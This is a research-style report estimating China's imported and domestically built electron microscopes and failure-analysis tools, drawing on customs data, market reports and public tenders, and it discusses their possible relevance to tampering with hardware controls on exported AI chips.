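# China's access to chip failure-analysis tools and its domestic electron microscope industry

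## What failure-analysis tools do and why they matter for controlled AI chips

Failure analysis means finding the physical cause of a fault in a chip. An engineer takes a chip that has failed an electrical test, narrows the fault down to a small region, cuts into that region and looks at it under an electron microscope. Chip factories do this constantly because some of the chips they make never work. The share that does work is called the yield. As *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) explains, engineers study a single faulty chip to adjust production and raise the yield of later runs. The industry calls this yield learning.

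The same instruments could also help defeat controls built into AI chips. The US Congress is close to requiring that exporters of advanced AI chips have some means of showing where the chips end up, and researchers have proposed building much stronger controls into the silicon. To defeat those stronger controls, a state laboratory would need to look inside a finished chip and perhaps alter it, which failure-analysis tools are designed to do. Chinese factories and laboratories have bought many such tools abroad, and several Chinese firms now build some of them at home. How much China could do with them depends on their number and quality, and on who operates them.

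### The instruments

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a focused beam of electrons across a surface, and a detector records the electrons that come off at each point. A computer assembles the readings into an image of the surface and very little beneath it, so analysts have to open the chip first. Factories also use a specialised version, the CD-SEM, on the production line to measure the widths of features on whole wafers (the silicon discs on which they make chips).

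A transmission electron microscope (TEM) sends electrons through a very thin slice of material and can resolve rows of atoms. Preparing the slice is the hard part. It is 10 to 30 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), according to *Nanoprobing*, an explainer from Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large American maker of these instruments. An engineer who cuts in the wrong place misses the defect and has to start again on another chip, if one is available.

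The focused ion beam (FIB) does the cutting. Ions are far heavier than electrons, so the beam knocks atoms out of whatever it hits. With a suitable gas in the chamber, it can also deposit new material. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) lists the main uses in the chip industry as isolating faults, preparing TEM slices, repairing photomasks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and circuit edit, which means changing the wiring of a finished chip, normally to test a design correction before paying for new masks. Engineers first made circuit edits with gallium ions. Later machines used neon, and researchers have used them to cut trenches as narrow as 14 nanometres.

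Most laboratories now buy the ion beam and the electron microscope as one machine, the FIB-SEM or dual-beam system, which lets the operator cut with one beam and watch with the other. Kirby and Gu write in *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices* that most failure-analysis jobs now involve some ion-beam preparation. They work for Thermo Fisher, which sells FIB-SEMs, but their workflow does use one at nearly every stage between the failed chip and the final image.

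The last instrument is the nanoprober, which places very fine needles on single transistors or wires and measures them electrically. Thermo Fisher Scientific sells one kind that guides the needles with a scanning electron microscope and another that uses atomic force microscopy, in which a fine tip traces the surface.

### One fault, from test to cause

In *SRAM Physical Failure Analysis Challenges in Technology Nodes Beyond 14 nm* (2020), Saujauddin, Davidson and Chen describe a routine case at GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker. The fault lay in one cell of SRAM, the fast memory on the same silicon as the processor. Each cell stores one bit and usually has six transistors. *SRAM Single Bit Cell Soft Failure and Nano-probing Methods* (2024) reports that single-cell "soft" failures, in which a cell fails only under some operating conditions, have become the main way SRAM fails.

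The team began in the usual way, by cutting straight into the suspect cell with the ion beam and taking an SEM image of the exposed face. The image showed something odd, but the resolution was too low to be sure that it would make the cell fail.

So the team took a new sample, removed the layers of wiring from the top down and put needles on the cell's transistors. A pull-down transistor switched on at the wrong voltage, and the shift was large enough to explain the failure. The engineers now knew which transistor to slice for a TEM sample, and the image showed abnormal material in its gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off. Once they know the defect and its location, process engineers can go back to the production step that forms the gate.

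Sometimes even TEM images aren't enough to identify a defect. Saujauddin also reports a case in which engineers couldn't tell what had gone wrong from two TEM views, one from the side and one from above. They then used tomography, which combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. It showed that part of a fin, the upright strip of silicon that carries the transistor's current, had been etched away and that gate material had filled the hole.

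Chips made with older processes are easier to analyse. In *A Novel Approach for Fault Detection and Failure Analysis*, Eberwein, Aglieri Rinella and colleagues (2026) traced recurring short circuits in a large sensor chip to their cause without a nanoprober or a TEM. The chip was for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the foundry had made it with a 65-nanometre process, several generations behind current AI chips. The team measured the resistance between pairs of power lines, raised the voltage in small steps and watched for hot spots with a thermal camera. Each camera pixel covered 50 micrometres, a very large area compared with those in the GlobalFoundries case. Overlaying the hot spots on the design drawings showed that 147 of 156 shorts fell where the top two metal layers had a particular layout. A FIB-SEM cut at one hot spot exposed a bridge between the lines, which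 X-ray analysis identified as copper. The foundry recommended new design rules to prevent such bridges.

### Resolution and the parts of a microscope

An instrument's resolution is the smallest distance at which it can show two points as separate. In the catalogue that accompanies Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Focused ion beam scanning electron microscopy*, the entry-level desktop SEM resolves just under 15 nanometres, the best full-size SEMs get below one nanometre, and a 200-kilovolt TEM in scanning mode gets below a tenth of a nanometre. Microscopes of this last kind are also used outside chip factories. *Morphological and chemical changes in Cd-free colloidal QD-LEDs during operation* describes a study of light-emitting devices at a university facility, MIT.nano, using an electron probe 0.07 nanometres wide.

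For TEMs, "resolution" can refer to several different measurements, and a comparison between two makers can be badly misleading if it mixes them. Point resolution is the finest detail a viewer can read directly off the image. Lattice resolution is the finest spacing at which rows of atoms in a crystal appear as stripes. It is usually a smaller number, which makes the microscope look better. Information resolution is the finest detail that reaches the image in any form, including detail that only later computation can recover. Makers also measure under favourable conditions, at a stated voltage and with a test sample that suits the instrument, so engineers may never achieve the advertised figure in their own work.

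An electron microscope's image quality depends on a few parts, including the electron source. Cheap instruments use a hot tungsten filament or a heated crystal. High-resolution ones use a field-emission gun, in which a strong electric field draws electrons from an extremely sharp tip, producing a brighter, steadier and narrower beam. The gun accounts for part of the difference between Thermo Fisher's entry-level desktop model and a similar one that has a field-emission gun and a resolution better than 2 nanometres.

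A high-voltage supply accelerates the electrons, to between 1 and 30 kilovolts in a typical SEM and up to 300 in a TEM. The supply has to be very steady, because electrons with slightly different energies focus at slightly different points. Magnetic or electrostatic lenses focus the beam. These lenses all have built-in errors, called aberrations, and the most expensive TEMs have extra lens systems to correct them. The stage holds and moves the sample, and any drift of a few nanometres during an exposure blurs the image.

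Detectors collect electrons from the sample to form the image, and X-rays to identify its elements, as in the CERN case. Software aligns the beam, moves the stage to a given address on the chip and, on newer machines, cuts TEM slices overnight without an operator. A firm may be good at most of this and still depend on another supplier for the gun or the power supply, so whether China can build an electron microscope is a less useful question than it seems.

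### Why smaller nodes need better tools

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length such as 65, 7 or 2 nanometres. The number once matched a dimension on the chip. It is now closer to a brand name, although a smaller number still means smaller, more densely packed transistors.

Shrinking transistors affect every step of failure analysis. Engineers have long used lasers and sensitive cameras to find the rough location of a fault. Kirby and Gu say these tools narrow it to a few hundred nanometres, which may be close enough on an old chip. On a recent one, an area that size holds many transistors, and the engineer needs to narrow the fault to a few of them, or to tens of nanometres, before cutting a slice. Kirby and Gu put the gain from probing with an electron beam instead of light at about tenfold. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced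 GAA Device FA* (2026) also reports that light alone no longer pinpoints the fault in 2-nanometre test circuits, so engineers went from a camera to a nanoprober and then to a TEM. Thermo Fisher Scientific advertises a nanoprober that can identify the one faulty transistor among the six in a 7-nanometre memory cell.

Changes in chip structure also make faults harder to find. In the newest transistors, the gate surrounds the channel, so a defect can be on any side. Some new designs put the power wiring on the back of the chip, where it blocks the laser light that engineers used to shine in from that side, so they must first remove material with an ion beam. Manufacturers also increasingly stack several pieces of silicon in one package, as they do in AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026), an industry survey, describes how stacking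 spreads faults across buried joints and bonded surfaces, and argues that laboratories need better coordination between tools and teams as much as they need better instruments.

Whether a microscope is good enough depends on the chip and the fault. A FIB-SEM that works well for a 28-nanometre production line may be of little use for finding a fault in a single 3-nanometre transistor, but adequate for finding a bad solder joint in the package around it.

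### Controlled chips and the overlap with tampering

A governed accelerator is an AI chip with built-in hardware that limits, reports or licenses its use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) surveys the main proposals. A chip could produce trustworthy records of its location or how much computation it has done. With offline licensing, it would run only while it held a valid cryptographic licence. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who used to design chips, described a simple version to Reuters in 2025, in which regulators would require chips to be trackable and a chip without a proper licence would not start up. He said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products.

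The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would require only location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that by December 4, 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, but the Act was not yet law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition that a House committee approved in March, under which a "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit at the customer's site. An exporter could therefore comply without adding any new control to the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the toughest option as one in which the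 chip signals its own location. Electron microscopes are irrelevant to an audit, but they begin to matter when the control is built into the chip. They matter most for licensing schemes like those O'Gara and colleagues discuss, which so far remain proposals.

An on-chip control is made of the same kinds of transistors, wires and memory cells as the rest of the chip. Instruments that image faulty transistors can therefore also image the control's transistors, and an ion beam that reroutes wires to test a design fix can also reroute the control's wires. Security researchers already use failure-analysis methods this way. *Modulation to the Rescue* applies two of them, one that detects heat and one that uses a scanning laser, to pick out particular circuits on a chip. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues regard strong anti-tamper protection as essential and count states among the possible attackers.

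The overlap has limits, though. The CERN team had the design drawings, and the GlobalFoundries team could ruin one sample and use another. Neither team needed the chip to work afterwards. Someone tampering with a foreign chip would probably have no drawings and would want the chip to work afterwards. This sort of tampering requires good tools, but having them does not guarantee success.

### What China has and what it could replace

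What China's laboratories can do with the tools they already have (the installed base) is a separate question from what they could replace or add if imports stopped, though the two are easily confused.

Microscopes already in China would still work after an export ban, but they would be harder to maintain. Ion sources and probe tips wear out, and a ban could also cut off the field engineers and certified spare parts that Thermo Fisher Scientific provides to its customers. American lawmakers treat sales and servicing separately for other chip equipment. The MATCH Act, another of the measures headed for the defence bill, would restrict both for machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing ban to a requirement for US permission.

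A factory trying to raise its yield needs many instruments and a steady flow of results. Kirby and Gu describe a TEM that delivers results on five to ten samples an hour. A state laboratory studying one model of chip might manage with a single good set of tools if it can work slowly. If imports stopped, the factories would presumably be affected first, while a laboratory with priority access to the best existing machines might notice little for some years. After that, parts would wear out and new chips would move to nodes that the old tools could not analyze, so China would have to rely increasingly on what its own firms could build.

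The evidence on China's access to failure-analysis tools is mostly separate from the evidence on its domestic electron microscope industry. A customs record of an imported TEM is evidence of access but hardly bears on what the domestic industry can do. A Chinese manufacturer's specification sheet is evidence about the industry and has little bearing on access, at least until somebody buys the machine.

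## Trade records and suppliers' sales: how many imported tools China holds

A survey in 1996 and 1997 found 756 TEMs and 1,165 SEMs in China. Chinese firms had built just over half of them, mostly low- and medium-grade models, and about 900 were imported. Most of those imports have probably been scrapped by now, so a current estimate has to be based on what China has bought since, and customs records are the natural place to start.

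### What the customs code covers

Customs offices around the world classify goods with a shared numbering system, which puts electron microscopes under heading 9012. China divides this heading into two codes. Code 90121000 covers all non-optical microscopes and diffraction equipment (instruments that work out a crystal's structure from the way it scatters a beam), so a desktop SEM for a teaching laboratory has the same code as a TEM that resolves single atoms. Code 90129000 covers parts and accessories. Both codes appear in a list, published by the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, of American goods that China exempted from retaliatory tariffs in 2023.

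China's imports of these instruments rose from $369 million in 2015 to $591 million in 2017 and $812 million in 2018, then fell to $797 million in 2019, according to the trade-statistics page *China - Import of Microscopes Other Than Optical Microscopes and Diffraction Apparatus*. By then China was the world's largest importer, ahead of South Korea ($685 million) and the United States ($391 million). South Korea has a much smaller research system than the United States, but it has Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the world's largest chipmakers. Its rank suggests that chip factories, and not only universities, account for a good part of this trade.

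The figures for later years are patchier. *China Import Data for Electron Microscopes Under HS Code 9012*, a page from TradeInt, a company that sells shipping records, puts China's imports for 2025 at $2.055 billion. That would mean growth of about 17% a year since 2019, a little slower than in the previous four years, so the figure could be right. But other details on the page are hard to trust. The companies it lists as importing into China include an Indonesian one and a Turkish one, and it lists China itself among the countries of origin. China does re-import some of its own goods, but *China - Re-Import of Microscopes Other Than Optical Microscopes and Diffraction Apparatus* puts the total for these microscopes at only $168,986 in 2019. The annual import total may come from sounder data than the list of companies, but it is still too doubtful to rely on heavily.

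Country figures from the United Nations trade database are more reliable. China imported $405 million of these instruments from Japan in 2024, according to Trading Economics' *China Imports from Japan of Optical, photo, technical, medical apparatus*. For 2023, Trading Economics gives $367 million from Czechia and $93 million from Germany. Czechia's own records show exports of these instruments to China of $484 million in 2025, also according to Trading Economics. That was 15% of everything Czechia sold to China that year. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Czech-China Economic Ties* puts electron microscopes second in its list of the main Czech exports to China in 2024.

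The latest figures for the three countries add up to about $980 million, less than half of TradeInt's total for 2025. The years don't match, so the sum is rough. If TradeInt is right, more than $1 billion must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the Netherlands and the United States, where Thermo Fisher has other factories, or from makers of wafer-inspection equipment.

### From countries to suppliers

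The most important foreign suppliers are Thermo Fisher, Hitachi High-Tech and JEOL of Japan, Zeiss of Germany, and Tescan of Czechia. Their accounts are little help in checking the customs data. Thermo Fisher reports its sales in China for the whole company, which earns far more from laboratory supplies and drug-industry services than from microscopes. Hitachi High-Tech is part of the Hitachi group and puts its microscopes in the same business as chipmaking equipment and medical analysers. JEOL and Zeiss also sell many products other than electron microscopes, and Tescan is privately owned.

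The country of origin is a better guide to each supplier's share. Thermo Fisher and Tescan both build electron microscopes in the Czech city of Brno, which explains why Czechia is one of China's main sources. Czechia was also the world's largest importer of parts for non-optical microscopes in 2019, at $145 million, according to *China - Import of Parts and Accessories for Non-Optical Microscopes*, presumably because the Brno factories assemble the parts into finished machines. The Japanese figure is mostly Hitachi and JEOL, and the German one is probably mostly Zeiss.

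On this reading, Thermo Fisher and Tescan together sold China about $370 million to $480 million of instruments a year from Brno alone, and the two Japanese firms together sold about $400 million. Customs values differ from revenue, since a supplier also earns money from installation and service contracts, and a local subsidiary may resell the machine at a higher price. But they show that no single supplier or country controls China's access. If the United States banned sales, China could still buy the Japanese machines unless Japan joined the ban.

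### Where FIB-SEMs and nanoprobers disappear

The instruments most useful for tampering with a chip, the FIB-SEM and the nanoprober, are the hardest to find in these records because neither has its own trade code. A FIB-SEM contains a scanning electron microscope, so it is normally classified under heading 9012 with other electron microscopes. An ion-beam machine without an electron microscope may fall under heading 8456, which covers machine tools that remove material, including those that use ion beams. If its main use is making chips or photomasks, it may instead fall under heading 8486, which covers chipmaking machinery.

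Customs could classify a nanoprober as either a microscope or an electrical tester. If it counts as a tester, it falls under heading 9030, which covers oscilloscopes and other instruments that measure electrical quantities. According to Trading Economics, China imported $482 million of goods under that heading from Japan alone in 2024, so a few dozen nanoprobers would not noticeably change the total.

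Heading 9012 also covers machines that have little to do with failure analysis. AllThatStats' *9012 Electron microscopes, proton microscopes and diffraction apparatus* shows that the European Union had a separate code from 1998 to 2019 for electron microscopes built to handle wafers or reticles (photomasks). CD-SEMs and similar production-line tools fit that description. China's code makes no such distinction, so the $405 million from Japan probably includes many CD-SEMs, a market Hitachi leads. CD-SEMs are expensive and essential to chip factories, but they would be of little use to a laboratory trying to cut into a packaged AI chip and reroute its wiring.

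This also makes it difficult to say how many tools Chinese chip factories hold. The South Korean comparison suggests that their share of imports is large. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026), a short summary by a chip-research firm, describes imports of chipmaking equipment as increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing, where the main factories are. Failure-analysis tools presumably follow the same pattern, since a new production line needs them from the first months, when its yield is lowest, but this is an inference from other kinds of equipment. The trade figures do not count the microscopes in factories or distinguish a factory's purchases from a university's.

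### The claim of 300 TEMs in 2022

The most often quoted figure for China's TEM imports is 300 microscopes in 2022, for 3 billion yuan ($416 million). The Korea Times' *China enters hi-tech imaging race with new 'core' electron microscope* and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company develops transmission electron microscope for chipmaking industry* both credit the newspaper Guangzhou Daily, so they are repeating one claim. The figure was reported when Bioland Laboratory, a research institute in Guangzhou, launched a Chinese-built TEM. Global Times' *China debuts first homegrown transmission electron microscope, breaking foreign monopoly* (2024) dates the launch to January 2024. A local newspaper covering it had some reason to stress how much China was spending abroad.

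The price works out to 10 million yuan per machine, which is believable because it matches an independent figure. 博众精工's *关于放弃子公司增资优先认购权的监管工作函回复公告* (2026) is a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange by Bozhong Precision, an automation company that had just given up control of a subsidiary that makes TEMs. The subsidiary's managers put the usual market price of a 200-kilovolt TEM at about 10 million yuan. However, the figures would also match if somebody had multiplied a rough count of machines by the going price. The count can't have come straight from the published customs totals, because code 90121000 doesn't separate TEMs from other instruments. It must have come from individual declarations, from the suppliers, or from an estimate.

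Guangzhou Daily's total for 2022 is harder to accept. Bozhong quotes a consultancy's estimate that the entire Chinese market for TEMs was worth 1.87 billion yuan in 2024, up 6.8% on the year before, which implies about 1.75 billion in 2023. If Guangzhou Daily was right, the market must have shrunk by more than 40% in 2023 and then returned to steady growth.

Tax can't explain the gap. Treayo's *What is the China import tariff for HS 90121000 (非光学显微镜及衍射设备)?* lists no import duty on these instruments but a 13% value-added tax. Customs values exclude this tax and market figures often include it, so the market figure should be the larger of the two. Sales of Chinese-made TEMs would also raise the market figure, although there were hardly any. According to Bozhong, China had until recently imported all its mid-range and high-end TEMs.

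These estimates imply very different Chinese shares of the world market. The Korea Times puts global TEM sales in 2022 at $825 million, so $416 million would mean that China bought half of all TEMs sold, by value. Bozhong cites a global figure of $729 million for 2024, which gives China about 36%. Market Glass (2025), another market-research firm, puts the global market at $1.1 billion in 2024 and expects the Chinese market to grow 14.7% a year to $427 million by 2030. That implies a Chinese market of about $187 million in 2024, or 17% of the world total.

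Estimates of China's share run from a sixth to a half, and three market research firms give different figures for the size of the world market. The sources probably count different things. The newspaper's 3 billion yuan may include other kinds of electron microscope, or orders that suppliers delivered later, and the consultancy may have missed some of the most expensive TEMs, which cost several times the usual price. One of them could well be wrong. The 2022 claim is best treated as an upper limit on annual imports. The consultancy's figure for 2024, which works out at 187 machines at 10 million yuan each, is a reasonable lower limit.

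### A worked estimate of the stock

The simplest way to estimate the installed base is to multiply the number of machines China buys each year by the number of years each one lasts. China buys between 187 and 300 TEMs a year. Their service life has to be assumed, and ten years is a cautious figure for an instrument this expensive, while fifteen is realistic with regular maintenance. Some last longer, but machines that old are seldom good enough for work on recent chips.

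SEMs are harder to count. 智研咨询 (Zhiyan Consulting), a Chinese market-research firm, puts demand in China at 226 machines in 2015, 435 in 2021 and about 465 in 2022. These numbers look too low. Bozhong puts the whole Chinese market for electron microscopes at 6.149 billion yuan in 2024, and subtracting TEMs leaves about 4.28 billion. If buyers had spent that on only 465 machines, the average price would have been more than 9 million yuan, nearly as much as a TEM. A good field-emission SEM usually costs a few million, and a basic one much less. Either Zhiyan's count misses a lot of machines or the 4.28 billion includes many FIB-SEMs and factory tools. Assuming an average price of 3 million yuan gives a high estimate of about 1,400 machines a year.

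Multiplying this year's purchases by ten or fifteen assumes that China bought as many machines a decade ago, but the customs totals for 2015 to 2019 show that it bought fewer. The last column of the table therefore assumes that purchases grew by 7% a year, close to the consultancy's rate for TEMs.

| Instruments | Case | Bought per year | Years in service | Simple stock | Stock allowing for growth |
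|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMs | Low | 187 | 10 | 1,870 | about 1,400 |
| TEMs | High | 300 | 15 | 4,500 | about 2,900 |
| SEMs and FIB-SEMs | Low | 465 | 10 | 4,650 | about 3,500 |
| SEMs and FIB-SEMs | High | 1,400 | 15 | 21,000 | about 13,600 |

The TEM rows are close to a count of imported machines. The SEM rows include Chinese-made machines, which neither source separates out, so the imported stock is smaller than those rows show. Faster growth would also lower every figure in the last column. If TEM purchases grew by 20% a year, closer to the growth rate of the whole customs heading before 2019, the range would fall to between 940 and 1,700. Market Glass's estimate of the Chinese market gives about 1,000, assuming ten years' service and 7% growth.

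The customs totals allow a rough check of both cases. China imported $3.06 billion of these instruments from 2015 to 2019. If imports had then stayed at the 2019 level, the total by the end of 2025 would be about $8 billion. If they had climbed steadily to TradeInt's figure, it would be nearer $12 billion. At the prices assumed above, all the machines in the low case would have cost about $3.4 billion, less than half of the smaller total. Those in the high case would have cost about $9.7 billion, which fits much better. Some of the import money certainly went on production-line tools, diffraction equipment and unusually expensive microscopes, but the low case can be right only if most of it did.

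China probably has between 1,000 and 3,000 imported TEMs and several thousand imported SEMs, including an unknown number of FIB-SEMs. Which end of that range is correct matters a good deal to a factory engineer worried about yield, but much less to a state laboratory that needs only one good set of tools, since even the lowest estimate leaves it hundreds of TEMs to choose from. The number of suitable FIB-SEMs and nanoprobers is far more likely to limit the laboratory, and trade data don't show how many there are.

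### What else the records leave out

Even a perfect count of imports would be a poor guide to the tools' quality. The customs value gives some indication of the model, but a $1.4 million entry could be a new mid-range TEM or a used top-of-the-range one, because second-hand instruments enter under the same code as new ones, at whatever price the importer declares. Trade records also don't show whether a machine still works. China imported only $43 million of microscope parts in 2019, about a twentieth of what it spent on complete instruments. The installed base may have been young and needed few repairs, or many spares, such as pumps and power supplies, may have entered under other headings.

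Shipping records also often omit the real buyer, because a trading company may import the tool on a customer's behalf. TradeInt lists Jiangsu Yizhong Electronic Trading as an importer, for example, but the entry doesn't show whether the eventual user was a university, a chip factory or a military institute. Public tenders are more useful for identifying buyers, since they usually name the institution that wants the machine.

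Re-exports to and from China both complicate the count. China records imports by country of origin, so a Czech microscope that a dealer in Singapore buys and sends on to Shanghai should count as Czech in China's figures, but Czechia may have recorded it as a sale to Singapore. Relatively few machines seem to leave China after they arrive. TradeInt's *China Export Data for Electron and Diffraction Microscopes Under HS Code 901210* puts exports at about $71 million in 2025, roughly 3% of the company's import figure, and some of those exports will have been Chinese-made. Trade statistics also don't show when an owner sells, lends or gives a microscope to another laboratory within China after it has cleared customs.

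## Tenders and equipment registers: which institutions own the tools

Public tenders supply some of the names missing from customs records. A Chinese university or state institute that buys an expensive microscope with government money normally has to advertise the purchase, and many of the tender documents stay online afterwards.

### From notice to installed machine

On October 31, 2025, Nanjing Forestry University advertised for a field-emission SEM on Jiangsu province's procurement website. It set a budget of 3.45 million yuan and gave suppliers three weeks to bid. It wanted the microscope for fields including semiconductors, geology and biomedicine. Three days later the university advertised for another, with higher resolution and a ceiling of 3.5 million yuan. The second microscope also had to take blocks of wood, cement and asphalt. Neither notice names a brand, because the university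 had not yet chosen one.

The buyer also decides whether foreign makers can compete. Xi'an Jiaotong University allowed imports when it sought an SEM, but a box left blank on its standard form means that only Chinese products are accepted. Some purchases go through a separate international route. 上海市疾病预防控制中心 (2026), Shanghai's disease-control centre, required bidders for a biology TEM to register on a trading platform designated by the Ministry of Commerce. It accepted bids only from manufacturers and their authorised dealers.

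After a panel compares the bids, the buyer publishes an award notice, which normally gives the winning supplier, price, brand and model. Some buyers also publish the contract. In November 2025 Henan Polytechnic University agreed to pay 13,986,860 yuan for a Talos F200X G2, a 200-kilovolt TEM that Thermo Fisher builds in Brno. The price also covered equipment to heat samples to 1,200°C and stretch them under the beam, a backup power supply, soundproofing and a pit to damp vibrations. The total was about 4 million yuan more than the usual price that Bozhong's managers gave for a 200-kilovolt TEM. Because an award can include such extras, its price can be a poor guide to the price of the microscope alone.

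The seller was an import-export company in Guangdong, so a shipping record might show only that company's name. The contract connects the machine to the university, which makes it much better evidence of ownership. It is weaker evidence that the university has a working microscope, because the supplier had twelve months to deliver and the university would withhold the last 30% of the price until the machine passed its final tests. A count of awards can therefore include machines a year before they are in use, as well as any that never arrive.

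### The 534 SEMs of 2025

Across China, 385 buyers bought 534 SEMs through tenders in 2025 for 1.8 billion yuan, according to 观研报告网's *中国扫描电子显微镜行业发展趋势分析与未来前景研究报告（2026-2033年）* (2026), the outline of a market report by the Chinese research firm Guanyan. The average price was about 3.37 million yuan, or roughly $470,000. That is close to both of Nanjing Forestry University's budgets and a little above the 3 million yuan assumed in the high estimate of China's SEM stock.

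Guanyan breaks the spending down by type of buyer. The machine counts in the table below are based on the assumption that every group paid the average price, which is unlikely to be quite true.

| Buyers | Share of spending | Spending (million yuan) | Approximate number of SEMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 58.6% | 1,055 | 313 |
| Industrial companies | 19.2% | 346 | 103 |
| Research institutes | 13.0% | 234 | 69 |
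| Others | 9.2% | 166 | 49 |

The 534 SEMs went to 385 buyers, so at least 236 buyers bought only one. Buyers in Beijing spent 260 million yuan, more than twice as much as those in second-placed Guangdong. Sichuan and Zhejiang followed. Shanghai, one of the main centres of Chinese chipmaking, isn't in the top four, which suggests that the location of these tenders reflects where universities are rather than where chip factories are.

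The figure of 534 is hard to trace any further back. Guanyan attributes it to "award data" for 2025 without naming a dataset. The firm lists its general sources as the statistics bureau, the customs service, the National Information Centre and its own research, and none of the three public bodies is an obvious place to find a count of microscope awards. Most likely somebody added up published award notices. If so, the count depends on how many notices that person found and whether they included cheap desktop models.

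A bigger problem is that Guanyan puts total Chinese demand for SEMs in 2024 at 547 machines, almost the same as the number bought through tenders a year later. Private companies can buy microscopes without a public tender, so total demand should be well above the tender count. The most likely explanation is that Guanyan's demand figure is based mostly on tenders. Guanyan says demand grew by 10.41% a year from 2018 to 2024, which implies about 300 machines in 2018. Zhiyan's figures of 226 in 2015 and 435 in 2021 imply almost the same number for 2018, so the two firms may well be using the same data.

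The low case for China's total stock of SEMs is based on Zhiyan's count. If that count leaves out most of what private factories buy, the true number is probably some way above the low case.

### Foreign and Chinese brands

Guanyan counts 26 brands among the winning bids but doesn't give a split between foreign and Chinese brands. It says imports dominate the high end and names CIQTEK (国仪量子), a company in Hefei, as the strongest Chinese brand.

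The only percentage for the foreign share of China's SEM market, 70%, comes from China.com's *高端电镜自主破局，筑牢先进制造“纳米之眼”* (2026), a promotional article for the Chinese SEM maker Huiran Technology. The article also attributes nearly all of the market for high-end field-emission models to foreign firms. Huiran sells a field-emission SEM as a replacement for imports, so it has some interest in making foreign dominance look severe. The article doesn't make clear whether the 70% is measured by number of machines or by value.

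If the 70% foreign share refers to machines and applied to the 2025 tenders, about 374 of the 534 SEMs were foreign and 160 were Chinese. The foreign share of the money would probably be higher, because Chinese firms are strongest in cheaper models. Guanyan also reports that field-emission SEMs now make up most tender orders. The foreign share could fall as procurement rules change. *2026年宝山区中小学扩班设备采购公开招标文件* (2026), a Shanghai school-equipment tender from 上海市宝山区教育基建设备资产管理中心, already gives domestic products a 20% price preference.

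### FIB-SEMs and TEMs

Guanyan's total covers neither FIB-SEMs nor TEMs. BidsFactory's *Announcement of Bid Evaluation Results for Focused Ion Beam-Scanning Electron Dual-Beam Microscope*, a page on a website that collects tenders, records the purchase of a FIB-SEM in Shanghai. It doesn't identify the buyer, the brand or the price. BidsFactory guesses that the buyer is a research institution but files the tender under the manufacture of computers, communications and other electronic equipment, so an electronics company seems at least as likely. The funding entry, "spot exchange", probably means the buyer was paying in foreign currency, in which case the machine was an import.

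Market figures give a rough upper limit on how many FIB-SEMs China buys. Bozhong's figures leave 4.28 billion yuan for all electron microscopes other than TEMs in 2024. Guanyan puts the SEM market that year at 2.01 billion, which leaves about 2.27 billion for other types. Guanyan ranks FIB-SEMs between SEMs and TEMs on cost, so 7 million yuan is a reasonable guess at the price. At that price, 2.27 billion yuan would buy about 320 machines.

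The real number is probably lower. Some of the 2.27 billion may have been spent on production-line tools, and some on SEMs that factories bought privately and Guanyan missed. The two market figures also come from different firms, which may define the market differently. But even a quarter of the estimated number would be 80 new FIB-SEMs a year, far more than one state laboratory could use.

Individual TEM tenders are easier to find than to total, but they show how varied these microscopes are. The Shanghai disease-control centre wanted a biological model. Such microscopes usually run at lower voltages and are set up for good contrast in soft tissue, so they would be a poor choice for looking at transistors. On December 31, 2025, the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, advertised for an environmental TEM, which can image a sample while it reacts with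 a gas. The Academy's chemists buy such instruments to study catalysts. Henan Polytechnic's Talos is a general-purpose instrument, much closer to what a failure-analysis laboratory would choose. Many of China's imported TEMs, though, must be in biology departments and hospitals.

Some of the scanning electron microscopes (SEMs) sought in tenders would be little use for work on the transistors of a modern chip. Shanghai's environmental monitoring centre (上海市环境监测中心) set a maximum price of 1 million yuan for a small SEM to identify diatoms, microscopic algae that it uses to judge the health of rivers and lakes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' plasma physics institute (中国科学院等离子体物理研究所) asked for an SEM with a tungsten filament and a resolution of 3 nanometres to examine the inner wall of a fusion reactor.

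### Named owners and shared instruments

The documents described so far put names to a few of the machines. Only Henan Polytechnic's contract gives a model.

| Institution | Instrument | What the document shows | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henan Polytechnic University | Thermo Fisher Talos F200X G2 TEM | Signed contract, 13.99 million yuan | November 2025 |
| Nanjing Forestry University | Field-emission SEM | Tender, budget 3.45 million yuan | October 2025 |
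| Nanjing Forestry University | Higher-resolution field-emission SEM | Tender, ceiling 3.5 million yuan | November 2025 |
| Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics | Environmental scanning TEM | Tender | December 2025 |
| Shanghai disease-control centre | Biological TEM | Tender | May 2026 |
| Shanghai environmental monitoring centre | Small SEM | Tender, ceiling 1 million yuan | Delivery due May 2026 |
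| Guangzhou University | TEM, already installed | Draft repair contract | 2025 |

China's science ministry runs a national online register that can show which large research instruments institutions already own, whereas tenders record what they are buying. The register supports a 2014 instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, that publicly funded institutions open such instruments to outside users. It covers instruments that cost 500,000 yuan or more, which includes almost every TEM and FIB-SEM and most SEMs. Entries normally give the model, the owner and the date the instrument went into service. Counting the register's SEMs, TEMs and FIB machines by model and year would be the most direct check on the estimates from trade data, at least for public institutions.

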